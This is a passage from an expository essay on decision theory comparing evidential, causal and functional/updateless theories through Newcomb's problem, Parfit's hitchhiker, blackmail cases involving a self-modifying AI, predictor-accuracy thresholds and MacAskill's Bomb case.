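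Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with Lewis that EDT manages the news, but they do not think that taking one box in Newcomb's problem is enough to prove it. The right answer to the problem is still in dispute, and FDT and Meacham's theory both favor one-boxing for reasons unrelated to news. FDT's formula for expected utility has the same form as CDT's, and the two differ only in which facts they treat as outside the agent's influence.

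Isaacs and Levinstein use another case to show what is wrong with EDT. Kidnappers toss a fair coin to decide whether to free John or torture him. He then sees two lights, one after the other. Each is red with 90 percent probability if he faces torture and 10 percent if he does not. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is also red, and his captors then erase his memory. Paying makes a red light weaker evidence of torture. In one version, it lowers the probability John assigns to torture from 90 to about 87 percent, so an EDT agent pays. CDT and FDT agents don't, and Isaacs and Levinstein point out that people who pay are tortured just as often as people who don't.

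So there can be reasons to one-box other than avoiding bad news, and EDT has a fault that other one-boxing theories do not share. Isaacs and Levinstein do not claim to have shown that one-boxing is right, and they note that a causal decision theorist can still object that FDT relies on the wrong counterfactuals, and perhaps on bad metaphysics.

### Acting as if bound

The argument from commitment starts from something that causal decision theorists already accept:

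1. An agent that expected to meet an accurate predictor would bind itself in advance to cooperate, if it could.
2. If it is rational to bind oneself to an action, it is also rational to act as though one had.
3. So it is rational to cooperate even without having bound oneself.

An EDT agent would even pay to avoid information. Wells describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can look into the opaque box for free or pay not to. If the predictor is 90 percent accurate, an EDT agent that looks can expect only $101,000, because it will take both boxes whatever it sees. If it doesn't look, it will take one box and can expect $900,000, so it would pay up to $799,000 not to look. Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming, since economists commonly assume that a rational agent never expects to be worse off for learning something. An agent that keeps to its policy whatever it sees has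 no reason to pay not to look.

Binding oneself takes foresight and often money. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the predictor responds to what the agent will do, so an agent that reliably acts as if bound gets the same benefit without needing either.

Gauthier had defended a similar view about the Prisoner's Dilemma. MacIntosh outlines it in *Two Gauthiers?*. We do best by acquiring a disposition to cooperate with people who are similarly disposed, and once we have it, it is rational to act on it. In *Bombs and coconuts, or rational irrationality*, Parfit (2001) states Gauthier's principle that a disposition is rational if having it can be expected to be best for us, and that an act is rational if it results from such a disposition.

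Parfit rejects the second sentence. He argues that it may be rational to become someone who ignores threats, or even to make oneself temporarily insane, and still be irrational to act on that disposition when doing so is plainly self-destructive. By the time the hitchhiker reaches town, his willingness to pay has already got him the ride. Critics of Gauthier have added that the principle can also justify refusing to pay. If an act is rational because it comes from the best disposition to have, we need to know when the disposition has to be best, since the hitchhiker's best disposition changes from paying to keeping the money once he is in town.

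The same dispute arises over Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make them ill for a day. They don't have to drink it, and by the afternoon they will already know whether they have the money. Some philosophers hold that a rational person can form the intention because the good reason for forming it is also a good reason to drink. In *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka’s Toxin Puzzle*, Levy examines two arguments for this claim, one of them Gauthier's, and concludes that both fail.

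A defender of UDT can answer that an agent that would reconsider in town never had the useful disposition. This explains why the agent cannot have both the rescue and the $1,000, but it does not rebut Parfit's claim that an agent can be lucky to have an irrational streak. The two sides disagree because the UDT agent judges paying from the desert, where it is part of the best plan, and Parfit judges it from the town. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that the argument from commitment gets its force from the argument from success, so it is doubtful that the argument from commitment adds much for someone who rejects the argument from success.

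### An agent that can rewrite itself

The third argument does not ask anyone to accept a new measure of success. It uses the CDT agent's own judgment:

1. An agent that follows the correct theory of choice should not want to replace it.
2. A CDT agent that expects to play against its own copy would replace CDT.
3. So CDT is not the correct theory of choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept that a CDT agent would want to replace CDT, and see nothing irrational in the change of plan. Another response is that the problem will solve itself. Soares and Fallenstein were writing about AI systems that can modify their own code, and one might expect such a system to repair a faulty decision procedure without help. They argue that a CDT agent would repair only part of it, and explain why with a timeline:

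- At time 1, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself.
- At time 2, someone copies it.
- At time 3, the agent and its copy each have a chance to rewrite themselves.
- At time 4, they play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other.

At time 1, the copy does not exist yet, and any change the agent makes to its own code will also be in the copy. Rewriting itself to cooperate therefore *causes* both players to cooperate. The agent gets 2 instead of 1, so CDT favors the change. If the agent misses this chance and gets another at time 3, its preferences are the same, but changing its code no longer changes the copy's. Cooperating would lower its payoff by 1 whatever the copy does, so it leaves its code alone. The copy does the same, and both defect.

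A CDT agent that can rewrite itself at a time *t* will therefore make itself do, from then on, whatever would have been best according to the causal facts at *t*. It will cooperate with predictors that study it after *t*, because the rewriting affects what they find, but not with predictors that studied it before *t*.

Soares and Fallenstein use two blackmail cases to show why this matters. In *counterfactual blackmail*, a researcher has obtained the source code of a wealthy AI agent that trades stocks, and can predict the agent's behavior perfectly. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost the researcher and the agent at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending the researcher $100 million. Because the researcher doesn't want to lose money either, they will release the virus only if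 the agent is almost certain to pay.

Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays $100 million to avoid losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An agent that would refuse never faces the threat, but only because the researcher acts on the forecast. If a CDT agent knew that someone was about to steal its code, it would bind itself to refuse. Updateless CDT solves the problem without any binding.

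*Retro blackmail* is the same except that the researcher has the agent's *original* source code and makes the forecast by working out what an agent with that code would do. After the researcher obtains the code, but before the decision about the virus, the agent can install a patch that would make it refuse all such demands. The researcher knows this and takes it into account.

Installing the patch seems like the obvious choice. But the forecast depends on the original code, which nothing the agent does now can alter, so a CDT agent considers what the patch would do in each of two cases.

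| | Original code would install the patch, so no virus | Original code would not install it, so the virus is released |
|---|---|---|
| Install the patch | Lose nothing | Refuse and lose $150 million |
| Don't install it | Lose nothing | Pay and lose $100 million |

Leaving the patch out is never worse than installing it and may save $50 million. This is the dominance argument for taking both boxes, applied to an agent's choice about its own code. An agent with the original code reasons this way and rejects the patch, so the researcher can count on payment and releases the virus. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that a CDT agent might pay up to $49 million to avoid the patch.

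The agent would refuse the patch even if someone offered it before the researcher had the code, because the forecast would still depend on the original code and not on any changes the agent later made to itself. Updateless CDT does not solve the problem either, because it also treats the forecast and the agent's choice as separate. A UDT agent assumes that the researcher's calculation will match its own decision about the patch. That leaves only the top left and bottom right cells of the table, and losing nothing is better than losing $100 million.

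Yudkowsky and Soares believe that an FDT agent would not want to replace its theory, at least in the kind of problem they consider fair. They test this in a similar case with smaller sums, where paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $1,000,000 if the threat has been made. If the blackmailer has a 0.0009 probability of wrongly predicting that a refusing agent will pay, a policy of refusing costs $900 on average. A policy of paying costs $1,000, since the blackmailer will always threaten an agent that pays. The FDT agent therefore refuses even after receiving the letter, and sees no benefit in switching to CDT. If the error rate were above 0.1 percent, paying would cost less on average and the agent would pay.

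Whether stability is a sign of correctness is less clear. A strange enough environment can give an agent a reason to abandon any theory, and nobody thinks a theory is false because someone might pay people to stop believing it. The blackmail cases show only that the choice of a CDT agent's original theory still matters even if the agent can rewrite itself, because other people may already have made forecasts from the code it started with.

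### Schwarz's criticism

The decision theorist Wolfgang Schwarz refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and asked for major revisions. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, later explained why he was not convinced. He imagines someone with a secret that would ruin them if it came out. A blackmailer will keep quiet in exchange for a single payment of $1. Blackmailers of this kind are extremely good at telling who will pay, though not infallible, and the victim is certain never to be in such a position again, so refusing would not build a useful reputation. An FDT agent refuses and accepts ruin. Schwarz calls this recommendation "insane". The victim already faces the threat, and avoiding it is no longer one of the options. (The Bomb case makes the same complaint with a life at stake.)

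Schwarz admits that this is a clash of judgments which neither side can settle from neutral premises. He replies that the success argument depends on which agents we compare. Among people who already face blackmail, those who follow CDT do far better than those who follow FDT. The same is true among people who see a million dollars in a transparent box, and among those who see that the box is empty. FDT agents do better only if we also count how often each kind of agent ends up in each situation.

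A commenter on Schwarz's post answered that situations in which CDT agents do better are less likely to arise than those in which FDT agents do. In the hitchhiker problem, for example, if the driver is 99 percent accurate, an agent that refuses to pay is $1,000 better off in town than one that pays, but it gets to town only once in a hundred times. Schwarz agreed that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population. But he thinks a better test is which theory gives the better result in each decision problem, however the agent came to be in it. He said he could not prove this to someone who disagreed.

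He also offers a case meant to count against FDT on any measure. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist unhappily than not at all. So FDT tells him to have children. A CDT agent in his place has none and lives a better life. But this comparison requires that the CDT agent's father followed FDT, so the son benefits from a policy that he does not follow himself. Had his father followed CDT, he would probably never have been born.

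Schwarz suggests that changing what agents care about is another way to get most of the benefits of cooperation. Someone who cares as much about a twin's prison sentence as about their own has a good causal reason to stay silent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to submission will refuse a blackmailer, so blackmailers will leave them alone. Natural selection could have favored such feelings without anyone needing a new theory of choice. These agents would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never occur. His proposal may well explain why people keep promises, but it leaves open what an agent that cares only about money should do when it meets an accurate predictor, which is what the theories disagree about.

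His remaining objections concern how the theory works. Yudkowsky and Soares ask an agent to suppose that its decision function, a mathematical object, gives an output that it does not give. Mathematicians who suppose something impossible usually derive a contradiction from it, and anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT agents reasoned like that, they could conclude that taking both boxes would leave the second box empty, and also that it would leave it full. Schwarz wonders why the agent does not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses a certain action, which is possible. That would remove the logical impossibility, but it would not settle how much someone else's forecast would change with the supposition.

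### What counts as a fair test

No decision theory can do best in every problem. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a mind reader who pays $1,000,000 only to people who follow EDT. They therefore limit their claim to *fair* problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and its payoff depends only on what it does or would do in the problem at hand, not on how it decides. Newcomb's problem, Parfit's hitchhiker and both blackmail cases are fair by this standard. Bluecomb is unfair because the payoff depends on the agent's eyes.

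The definition can be hard to apply. Yudkowsky and Soares also count it as unfair to reward an agent in one problem for what it would do in another, as when the mind reader pays people who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Similarly, No-mega rewards agents for refusing to pay Omega. But if an agent might meet either Omega or No-mega, we can describe the two encounters as a single problem, in which the payoffs depend only on the agent's behavior within it. Whether No-mega is unfair therefore seems to depend on whether we count the encounters as one problem or two.

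Yudkowsky and Soares raise another difficulty themselves. Suppose someone punishes every player who takes the same action as a certain copy of an FDT agent. The punishment depends only on actions, yet an FDT agent will always lose and a CDT agent might win. It would be fairer to compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent who is punished for acting the same way as a copy of a CDT agent. They do not know of a general method for converting a problem that is unfair to one theory into the corresponding problem for another.

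Schwarz objects to the word "depends". A causal decision theorist can accept that a payoff should depend only on the agent's behavior but deny that Newcomb's problem meets this condition, because the payoff also depends on what is already in the box, which the agent cannot control. One-boxers and two-boxers face different boxes, just as Blue and Green do. If dependence includes logical dependence, the contents of the box follow from what the agent decides, and the comparison is fair. Calling the test fair therefore requires a position on what an agent's choice makes a difference to, which is what CDT and its rivals disagree about. Lewis called the argument over riches a standoff, and the fairness condition does not end it.

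### Commitment instead of rational choice

One recent proposal is that the two sides are answering different questions. Decision theory is about which choice is rational, while theories like UDT and FDT are about which commitments it would be good to have made. Everyone agrees that it is good to bind oneself before meeting a predictor. Since we can't foresee every such meeting, we might make one general commitment now to do whatever it would have been good to commit to. A hitchhiker who had made this commitment would pay the driver in town because of it, though he could admit that paying at that point gains him nothing and is even irrational.

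This describes almost the same behavior as FDT without claiming that the agent controls the past. It also lets Parfit and Schwarz keep most of their position, since they can still call the act irrational while agreeing that it is good to be someone who performs it. Refusing a blackmailer becomes easier to understand too, because we already know people who keep their word even when it harms them.

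Retro blackmail shows why it matters when the commitment starts. A commitment made today can causally influence only forecasts that people have yet to make. According to the proposal, hardly anyone has modeled a human being closely enough for earlier forecasts to make a difference. That seems right for people, but not for a program whose original code someone else has. The change of name also doesn't remove the need to work out what would follow from each possible commitment. When a predictor is only roughly accurate, a commitment to cooperate is worthwhile only if it changes the forecast often enough to make up for what the agent gives up by cooperating.

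## How accurate must the predictor be before cooperation pays?

Whether a commitment to cooperate is worth making depends on two amounts and two probabilities. Let *B* be what the agent gains if the predictor rewards it, and *K* what the agent gives up by cooperating. Let *c* be the probability that the predictor rewards an agent that cooperates, and *d* the probability that it rewards one that defects. On average a cooperator gets *cB* − *K* and a defector gets *dB*, so cooperating pays when

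(*c* − *d*) · *B* > *K*.

A predictor that rewarded nearly everyone would make everyone richer without giving anyone a reason to cooperate. The reason comes from the gap between *c* and *d*, which has to be wider than *K*/*B*. If the forecast is equally accurate for both choices, a cooperator gets the reward with probability *q*, and a defector gets it only when the predictor errs, with probability 1 − *q*. The condition is then

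2*q* − 1 > *K*/*B*, or *q* > ½ · (1 + *K*/*B*).

The formula takes for granted that the gap reflects a real dependence of the forecast on the choice, which is a further question.

### Three worked thresholds

In Newcomb's problem, *B* is $1,000,000 and *K* is $1,000, so *K*/*B* is 0.001 and one-boxing has the higher expected payoff when *q* is above 0.5005. A predictor at that threshold is right, on average, only one more time in 2,000 forecasts than a coin toss would be. The statistician Radford Neal gets the same threshold from EDT's formula in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026).

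In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the other player's choice takes the place of the forecast. Whatever the agent does, it gets 2 more if the other player cooperates, and cooperating always lowers its own payoff by 1. *K*/*B* is therefore 0.5, so the two players' choices must match more than 75 percent of the time for cooperation to be the better policy.

In counterfactual mugging, the agent has equal chances of being offered the $10,000 and being asked for $100. These probabilities cancel, leaving a ratio of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.505. If a biased coin made the request for money come up 90 percent of the time, a paying agent would give up $90 on average for a reward worth $1,000 on average, and the threshold would rise to 0.545.

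| | Threshold | Cooperate, *q* = 80% | Defect, *q* = 80% | Cooperate, *q* = 90% | Defect, *q* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | 50.05% | $800,000 | $201,000 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 75% | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Counterfactual mugging | 50.5% | $3,950 | $1,000 | $4,450 | $500 |

(The last row gives the average gain from each policy before the toss.)

At 70 percent accuracy the middle row would reverse, with 1.4 for cooperating and 1.6 for defecting. Lewis's claim that a replica need only predict slightly better than chance therefore depends a good deal on his payoffs, which are a million dollars and a thousand. With $10 and $1 in the boxes, as in a simulation in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), the threshold rises to 0.55.

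In Parfit's hitchhiker, the agent pays the driver only if she rescues it, so the expected cost is *cK* instead of *K*, and the threshold falls to about 0.50025. The difference is trivial here, but it would matter if the fare were a large fraction of the rescue's value.

### Overall accuracy can mislead

People usually describe a predictor with a single accuracy figure, such as "right 99 percent of the time", but that figure may be no guide to the gap. Suppose that 990 of 1,000 players take one box. A predictor that forecasts one-boxing for everybody is right 99 percent of the time, but it also fills the box for the ten who take both. So *c* and *d* are both 1, the gap is zero, and each two-boxer gets $1,001,000 while each one-boxer gets $1,000,000.

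As Neal explains, the philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 1975 that Newcomb's problem has no determinate answer if "highly accurate" means that the forecasts are nearly always right overall. Neal thinks it more natural to require the same accuracy among one-boxers as among two-boxers, which measures the predictor's skill however many people choose each way. Robert Stalnaker's first reaction to the problem shows how a predictor could be accurate overall without skill. He saw no puzzle in a predictor that was right 90 percent of the time, because he assumed that almost everyone would take both boxes and the predictor could simply forecast that. He soon learned that his assumption was wrong, but a predictor that always forecast two-boxing would have given nobody a reason to take one box.

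A skilled predictor can have nearly the same overall accuracy as one with no skill. In one of Neal's examples, 80 percent of the population are in a group where only 5 percent take one box, and the rest are in a group where 55 percent do. A predictor that forecasts the majority choice in each group correctly predicts 73 percent of one-boxers and 89 percent of two-boxers, or 87 percent of people overall. Predicting that everyone will take two boxes would be right 85 percent of the time. The two methods differ by only two percentage points in overall accuracy, but the gap between *c* and *d* is 0.63 for the first and zero for the second.

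To be equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, this predictor has to randomize. It can forecast one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and a randomly chosen 14 percent of the larger group, which makes it 77 percent accurate for both one-boxers and two-boxers. Its overall score is now lower than the no-skill predictor's, and the gap is still 0.54.

If the two accuracies differ, the threshold applies to their average, which is how Lewis stated the condition for the Prisoner's Dilemma. One accuracy can be very poor if the other is high enough. Neal considers a predictor that is right about 20 percent of one-boxers and 90 percent of two-boxers. The average accuracy is 55 percent, and one-boxing is worth $200,000 on average, against $101,000 for two-boxing. EDT therefore recommends taking one box, even though an agent who does so will probably leave with nothing. Neal wonders whether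 everyone who professes EDT would really take one box, and suspects that people would more readily cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same probabilities.

In a 1992 experiment by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, which Neal also discusses, 40 people answered several dozen questions and then chose between taking one box, which held either 250 points or nothing, and taking that box plus another that held 20 points. The experimenters told them that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. They also said that 92 percent of people who took one box had found the 250 points, compared with 17 percent of those who took both. By these figures, taking one box was worth 230 points on average and taking both was worth 62.5, but only 65 percent of the participants took one box.

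The program did not exist, and the stakes were about a dollar, so the result is weak evidence of what people would do for a million. But Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. Because they chose the rule using the same 40 people, its true accuracy is probably lower. One-boxing would still earn more points on average if the rule's accuracy, averaged across the two groups, stayed above 54 percent.

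### A record earned on other people

Even separate accuracy figures for cooperation and defection come from predictions about other people. An agent needs the values of *c* and *d* that apply to itself, given everything it knows, and these may differ from the predictor's record. Statisticians call this a reference-class problem. A person belongs to many groups, and a predictor can be accurate for some of them and inaccurate for others.

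Neal therefore counts a problem as a genuine Newcomb problem only if, given the agent's choice, nothing else the agent knows changes the probability that the forecast is right. A story from a 2019 paper by Viger, Hefer and Viger breaks this condition, apparently by accident. An oracle called Cassandra, who is right 99 percent of the time, asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant is one, and Neal argues that she knows such students overwhelmingly favor taking both boxes, so she can work out that her box is empty before she decides. Cassandra's record is genuine, but for this contestant the gap is zero and taking just one box would lose her $1,000.

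A contestant who randomizes can be in the same position. Suppose half the population take one box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. The predictor can tell the two halves apart but cannot predict the random draw, so it predicts one-boxing for the first half and two-boxing for the second. Its predictions are then correct for 80 percent of one-boxers and 80 percent of two-boxers. But a contestant who knows she is in the first half knows that her box is full whatever the draw. Nozick's rule that the box stays empty for anyone who leaves the choice to chance excludes this case.

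Neal works out what a participant should believe about a predictor that sorts people into categories and is right 70 percent of the time. If she knows both her category and the forecast for it, the gap is zero, as it was for Cassandra's contestant. If she has no idea which category she is in, the 70 percent applies to her. In an intermediate case, she knows her category but has no view on how its members tend to choose. If there are two categories, with 80 and 20 percent of the population, she should then expect the forecast to be right about 72 percent of the time in the larger category and 63 percent in the smaller. The predictor can reach 70 percent overall by doing well on the larger category, so its overall record is weaker evidence of its accuracy on the smaller one.

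The same thing happens with facts that only the participant knows, such as an unusual career or a headache that came on while she was deliberating. In one of Neal's examples, she has a trait that a fifth of the population shares and that the predictor does not use, and the accuracy she should expect falls to 56 percent. There is less reason for such doubts when the predictor has a very good record. A predictor that is right 90 percent of the time could be wrong about everyone in some unusual tenth of the population, and a participant could easily believe she is in that tenth. She would find it much harder to believe she is in the unusual 0.01 percent whom a 99.99 percent accurate predictor gets wrong.

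How much this matters depends on the threshold. In the most lopsided case that Neal computes, a participant in the smaller category should expect the forecast to be right 77 percent of the time if she takes one box but only 29 percent if she takes both. The gap between her chances of being predicted to one-box in the two cases is less than 0.06, down from 0.40. With Newcomb's payoffs, one-boxing still has the higher expected value under EDT, $769,000 compared with $714,000. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the gap must exceed 0.5 to favor cooperation, she should defect.

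Players in a Prisoner's Dilemma often have no record to go on. Neal imagines an embezzler, Alice, who knows only that the other player is an embezzler of the same general type. Her own choice is one more observation of how such people behave. If what she already knows is worth *n* earlier cases, evenly divided between cooperating and defecting, the probability that the other player cooperates is higher by 1/(*n* + 1) if she cooperates than if she defects. With Lewis's payoffs, under EDT she should cooperate unless she already has the equivalent of about a thousand cases. With payoffs of 2, 0, 3 and 1, she should cooperate only if *n* is less than one, which means she has almost no earlier evidence about people like herself.

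### What causal decision theory rejects

A causal decision theorist can accept nearly all of these figures, even for their own case. But they reject the step that multiplies the reward by *c* for one choice and by *d* for the other. CDT uses the same probability for both choices, so the reward cancels out and only the cost *K* is left.

Greater accuracy widens the gap between *c* and *d*, but the gap no longer appears in the calculation. An agent that knows it will take both boxes expects less money as the predictor improves, but at every level of accuracy it thinks taking one box would have given it $1,000 less.

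According to the same paper, this happens because CDT's model of the problem includes the agent's action but not the decision function that produces it. If another function reliably gives matching outputs and neither causes the other, CDT treats the two as independent. But CDT can accommodate the correlation. Neal, who defends two-boxing when the predictor relies on categories, points out that a forecast can be statistically linked to a choice without being caused by it. Neal is responding to David Wolpert and Gregory Benford, who hold that the problem is incompletely specified and that one way of completing it makes the forecast and the choice statistically independent. Two-boxers do not need to assume this independence, which would leave the predictor with no skill.

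Intuitions about accuracy fit neither EDT nor CDT well. Nozick assumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60 percent of the time, and that opinions would divide only when it was almost certain to be right. Neal thinks many people would take one box even at 60 percent. Arif Ahmed and Huw Price defended one-boxing on the ground that its average return is higher, using a predictor that is 95 percent accurate. Neal observes that their argument works just as well at 51 percent. EDT recommends one box whenever accuracy is above 50.05 percent, and CDT recommends both boxes at any accuracy, so neither explains why 99 percent should feel so different from 60 percent.

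### Perfect and nearly perfect predictors

To many people, a perfect predictor seems importantly different from one that is 99 percent accurate. If the predictor is infallible, the agent can get only $1,000,000 or $1,000, never $0 or $1,001,000. Dominance reasoning then seems to rely on comparisons with outcomes that cannot occur. Someone might therefore take one box when the predictor is perfect but both when it is nearly perfect.

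In *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* (2015), Ahmed argues that it is irrational to think it matters whether the predictor is infallible, meaning certain to be actually correct. He grants that this view is attractive, but attributes it to a well-documented cognitive illusion.

Simple arithmetic supports the charge that it is irrational to switch to one-boxing only when the predictor becomes perfect. Under EDT, one-boxing is ahead by $2,000,000 × *q* − $1,001,000, where *q* is the predictor's accuracy. Every percentage point of accuracy, including the last, adds $20,000 to the lead. Between 99.99 and 100 percent, the lead grows by only $200, from $998,800 to $999,000. Under CDT, two-boxing is ahead by $1,000 at every level of accuracy. The better choice therefore doesn't change between 99.99 and 100 percent under either theory. The illusion that it does may arise because people give too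 much weight to certainty. Reducing a risk from 1 percent to zero seems worth far more to them than reducing it from 2 percent to 1.

If Ahmed is right, a two-boxer cannot consistently make an exception for a perfect predictor. They must either take both boxes even when the predictor is certain to be right, or take one box at 99.99 percent accuracy as well, and then it is difficult to justify switching back to two boxes at any accuracy above 50.05 percent. The LessWrong post *Resolving Newcomb's Problem* also treats the infallible predictor as a limiting case, because the accuracy can come as close to 100 percent as we like without changing the nature of the problem. This continuity rules out the exception but doesn't favor either side, since a committed causal decision theorist already takes both boxes even with a perfect predictor.

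An agent can coherently take both boxes from a perfect predictor if "perfect" means only that the forecasts are actually correct. It can be certain that the forecast matches its choice and still hold that the forecast would have been wrong if the agent had chosen differently. Causal theorists take the same view of the game against an exact copy. But if the predictor would have been right *whatever* the agent chose, the million would have been there if the agent had taken one box and missing if it had taken both. A version of CDT that relies on such counterfactuals would then recommend one box. Added accuracy can't give a predictor this property, because accuracy concerns only the choices that people actually make.

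In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment gives a different reason to separate the cases. Kment thinks Newcomb's problem supports CDT but other examples support EDT, and proposes a theory meant to handle both. The theory judges an option by the possible worlds in which the agent takes it and everything the decision does not affect is as it actually is. If facts outside the agent's influence already determine the choice, no such worlds exist for the options the agent will not take, so CDT's dominance principle cannot hold in general. On this theory, the important question is whether something fixed the choice in advance, and a success rate of 99.99 percent does not settle that.

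Neal also connects accuracy with CDT by asking how anyone could build such a predictor. Sorting people into categories might achieve 70 or 80 percent accuracy. Neal argues that 99.99 percent would require a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts, because a choice can depend on a stray memory or a broken pencil. On a functionalist view, which holds that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, the simulated participant would be conscious. It would have the same thoughts as the real participant, and neither could tell whether it was the real one or the simulation.

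An agent in this position no longer finds that two-boxing dominates. If it is the real participant, taking one box costs $1,000. If it is the simulation, "taking" one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. With even odds of being either, the expected causal benefit of taking one box is

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500,

and CDT recommends one box. Since *q* does not appear in this calculation, the switch comes entirely from how the predictor works, and high accuracy matters only as a clue to that.

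The argument works only if the simulation cares what happens to the real participant. Neal thinks it would be bizarre if it did not, but accepts that CDT would then recommend taking both boxes as usual. The simulation must also be conscious, because an agent that knew simulations have no experiences would know it was not one. Neal would then treat the forecast like one based on categories. A UDT agent can take one box without settling either question, as long as the simulation gives the same answers as its own decision procedure. It already counts the predictor's calculation as a place where its decision has effects.

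## What should an agent do when it can see that the predictor was wrong?

In the original Newcomb's problem, the agent learns what the predictor forecast only after it has chosen. In the hitchhiker and transparent Newcomb problems, the agent finds out beforehand, and if the predictor is fallible, a few agents will see that the predictor was wrong about them. A UDT agent still follows its policy. Often it loses little by doing so, but in some cases it has to accept a disaster it could easily avoid.

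### The Bomb case

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes the best-known case of this kind. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left holds a live bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Long ago, a predictor simulated the agent to forecast its choice. If the simulation chose Right, she put a bomb in Left; otherwise, she left that box empty. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion (10^24). She left a note explaining that she forecast Right and therefore planted the bomb. The agent has a happy life but is the last person in the universe, so its choice can't affect its reputation or any later forecast.

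CDT and EDT agents pay the $100, while UDT and FDT agents take Left. Any agent that finds Left empty will take it for free, so the policies differ only in how they respond to a visible bomb. Let *D* be the loss from dying, in dollars.

| Response to a visible bomb | If the forecast is right | If the forecast is wrong | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | No bomb, lose nothing | Bomb, lose *D* | *D* / 10^24 |
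| Take Right | Bomb, lose $100 | No bomb, lose nothing | Just under $100 |

Taking Left is the cheaper policy unless *D* is more than about $10^26. An agent that counted its death as a loss of a trillion dollars would expect this policy to cost it a trillionth of a dollar. The calculation stays the same after the agent sees the bomb, because the choice it makes on seeing the bomb is also the choice the simulation made. If that choice is Left, the predictor almost certainly planted no bomb.

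UDT recommends Left only if the potential loss is below roughly $100 divided by the predictor's error rate. That threshold is about $100 million if the predictor errs once in a million forecasts, and $9,900 if it errs once in a hundred. At the higher error rate, a UDT agent that valued its life at $1,000,000 would pay.

The agent also has to trust the stated error rate. If there were a one-in-a-million chance that the story about the predictor was false and the bomb was there whatever the agent would do, a UDT agent that valued its life at more than $100 million would pay the $100. A commenter on MacAskill's post similarly argued that an agent who sees the bomb is more likely to be misinformed about the predictor than to be seeing her one mistake. No real agent could have good enough evidence to rule out being misinformed, so we can learn little from the case about what a UDT agent would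 do in practice. We can still use it to test the theory in principle, but for that we have to take the error rate as given.

The original description doesn't say what the simulation sees, which Wei Dai asked about in another comment. If the simulation sees an empty Left box, it takes Left, as any agent would, and a bomb can appear only by mistake. The agent's response to a bomb then had no effect on the prediction, so UDT agrees that the agent should pay. The theories disagree only if the simulation sees a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes the ambiguity by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do on seeing a bomb in Left.

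### A certain and pointless death

MacAskill bases his objection on a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If an agent is certain what state the world is in and what each action would bring, it should take the action with the highest payoff. It doesn't need expected utility, which is for choosing under uncertainty. A Bayesian might object that nobody is ever completely certain of an empirical fact. MacAskill replies that an agent is certain of whatever counts as its evidence, and that a similar principle would cover near-certainty. He finds the advice to take Left much less plausible than the worst advice from CDT or EDT.

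Several commenters replied that Guaranteed Payoffs also rules out paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, since an agent that has reached town is certain that paying will lose it $1,000 and gain it nothing. One commenter, Vaniver, described a bet on a fair coin in which the agent wins $2 or loses $1. The other party is a good predictor and pays only if it expects that the agent would have paid after losing. An agent that pays its losses gains 50 cents per bet on average, but one that follows Guaranteed Payoffs never pays when it loses, so it collects nothing when it wins.

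MacAskill can accept this. Like Parfit, he thinks it may be right to *be* someone who pays the driver even though paying is wrong. But many people think that the hitchhiker should pay and that the agent in Bomb should not take Left, and they need some other reason to treat the cases differently. One possible reason is that the hitchhiker who pays has already benefited from being someone who pays. In Bomb, the agents who benefit from the policy of taking Left never see a bomb, and the rare agent who does see one dies without having benefited. Counterfactual mugging is like Bomb in this respect, which may be why paying Omega seems stranger than paying the driver.

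Defenders of FDT answer that the policy succeeds in all but one of a trillion trillion cases. Abram Demski, who commented on a draft of MacAskill's post, compared the objection to a gambler's complaint after losing a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in their favor. Vaniver compared it to calling people fools for boarding a plane that later crashed. Demski added that nobody should pose a decision problem without saying how agents come to be in it. If there were no predictor, and one box held a bomb while the other cost $100, FDT would tell the agent to pay, but CDT and EDT treat this problem and the original as the same.

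The comparisons with gambling and flying miss an important difference, which is that the agent in front of the bomb can still take Right, while the gambler and the passenger can't undo their choices. The agent is more like a gambler who has lost but can still take back the stake. Vaniver's bet does let the loser do this, and the defender can reply that nobody would bet with a gambler who would take back the stake. The critic can agree and still hold that someone who has already lost does better to keep the dollar.

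The agent also can't strictly see that the predictor was wrong, because the predictor forecast Right, and that forecast is wrong only if the agent takes Left. The predictor is right about nearly everyone who sees a bomb, since they pay the $100. Defenders of taking Left think this shows that agents who would take Left hardly ever end up in this position. Critics object that the agent can still make the forecast correct for $100 and would rather burn to death.

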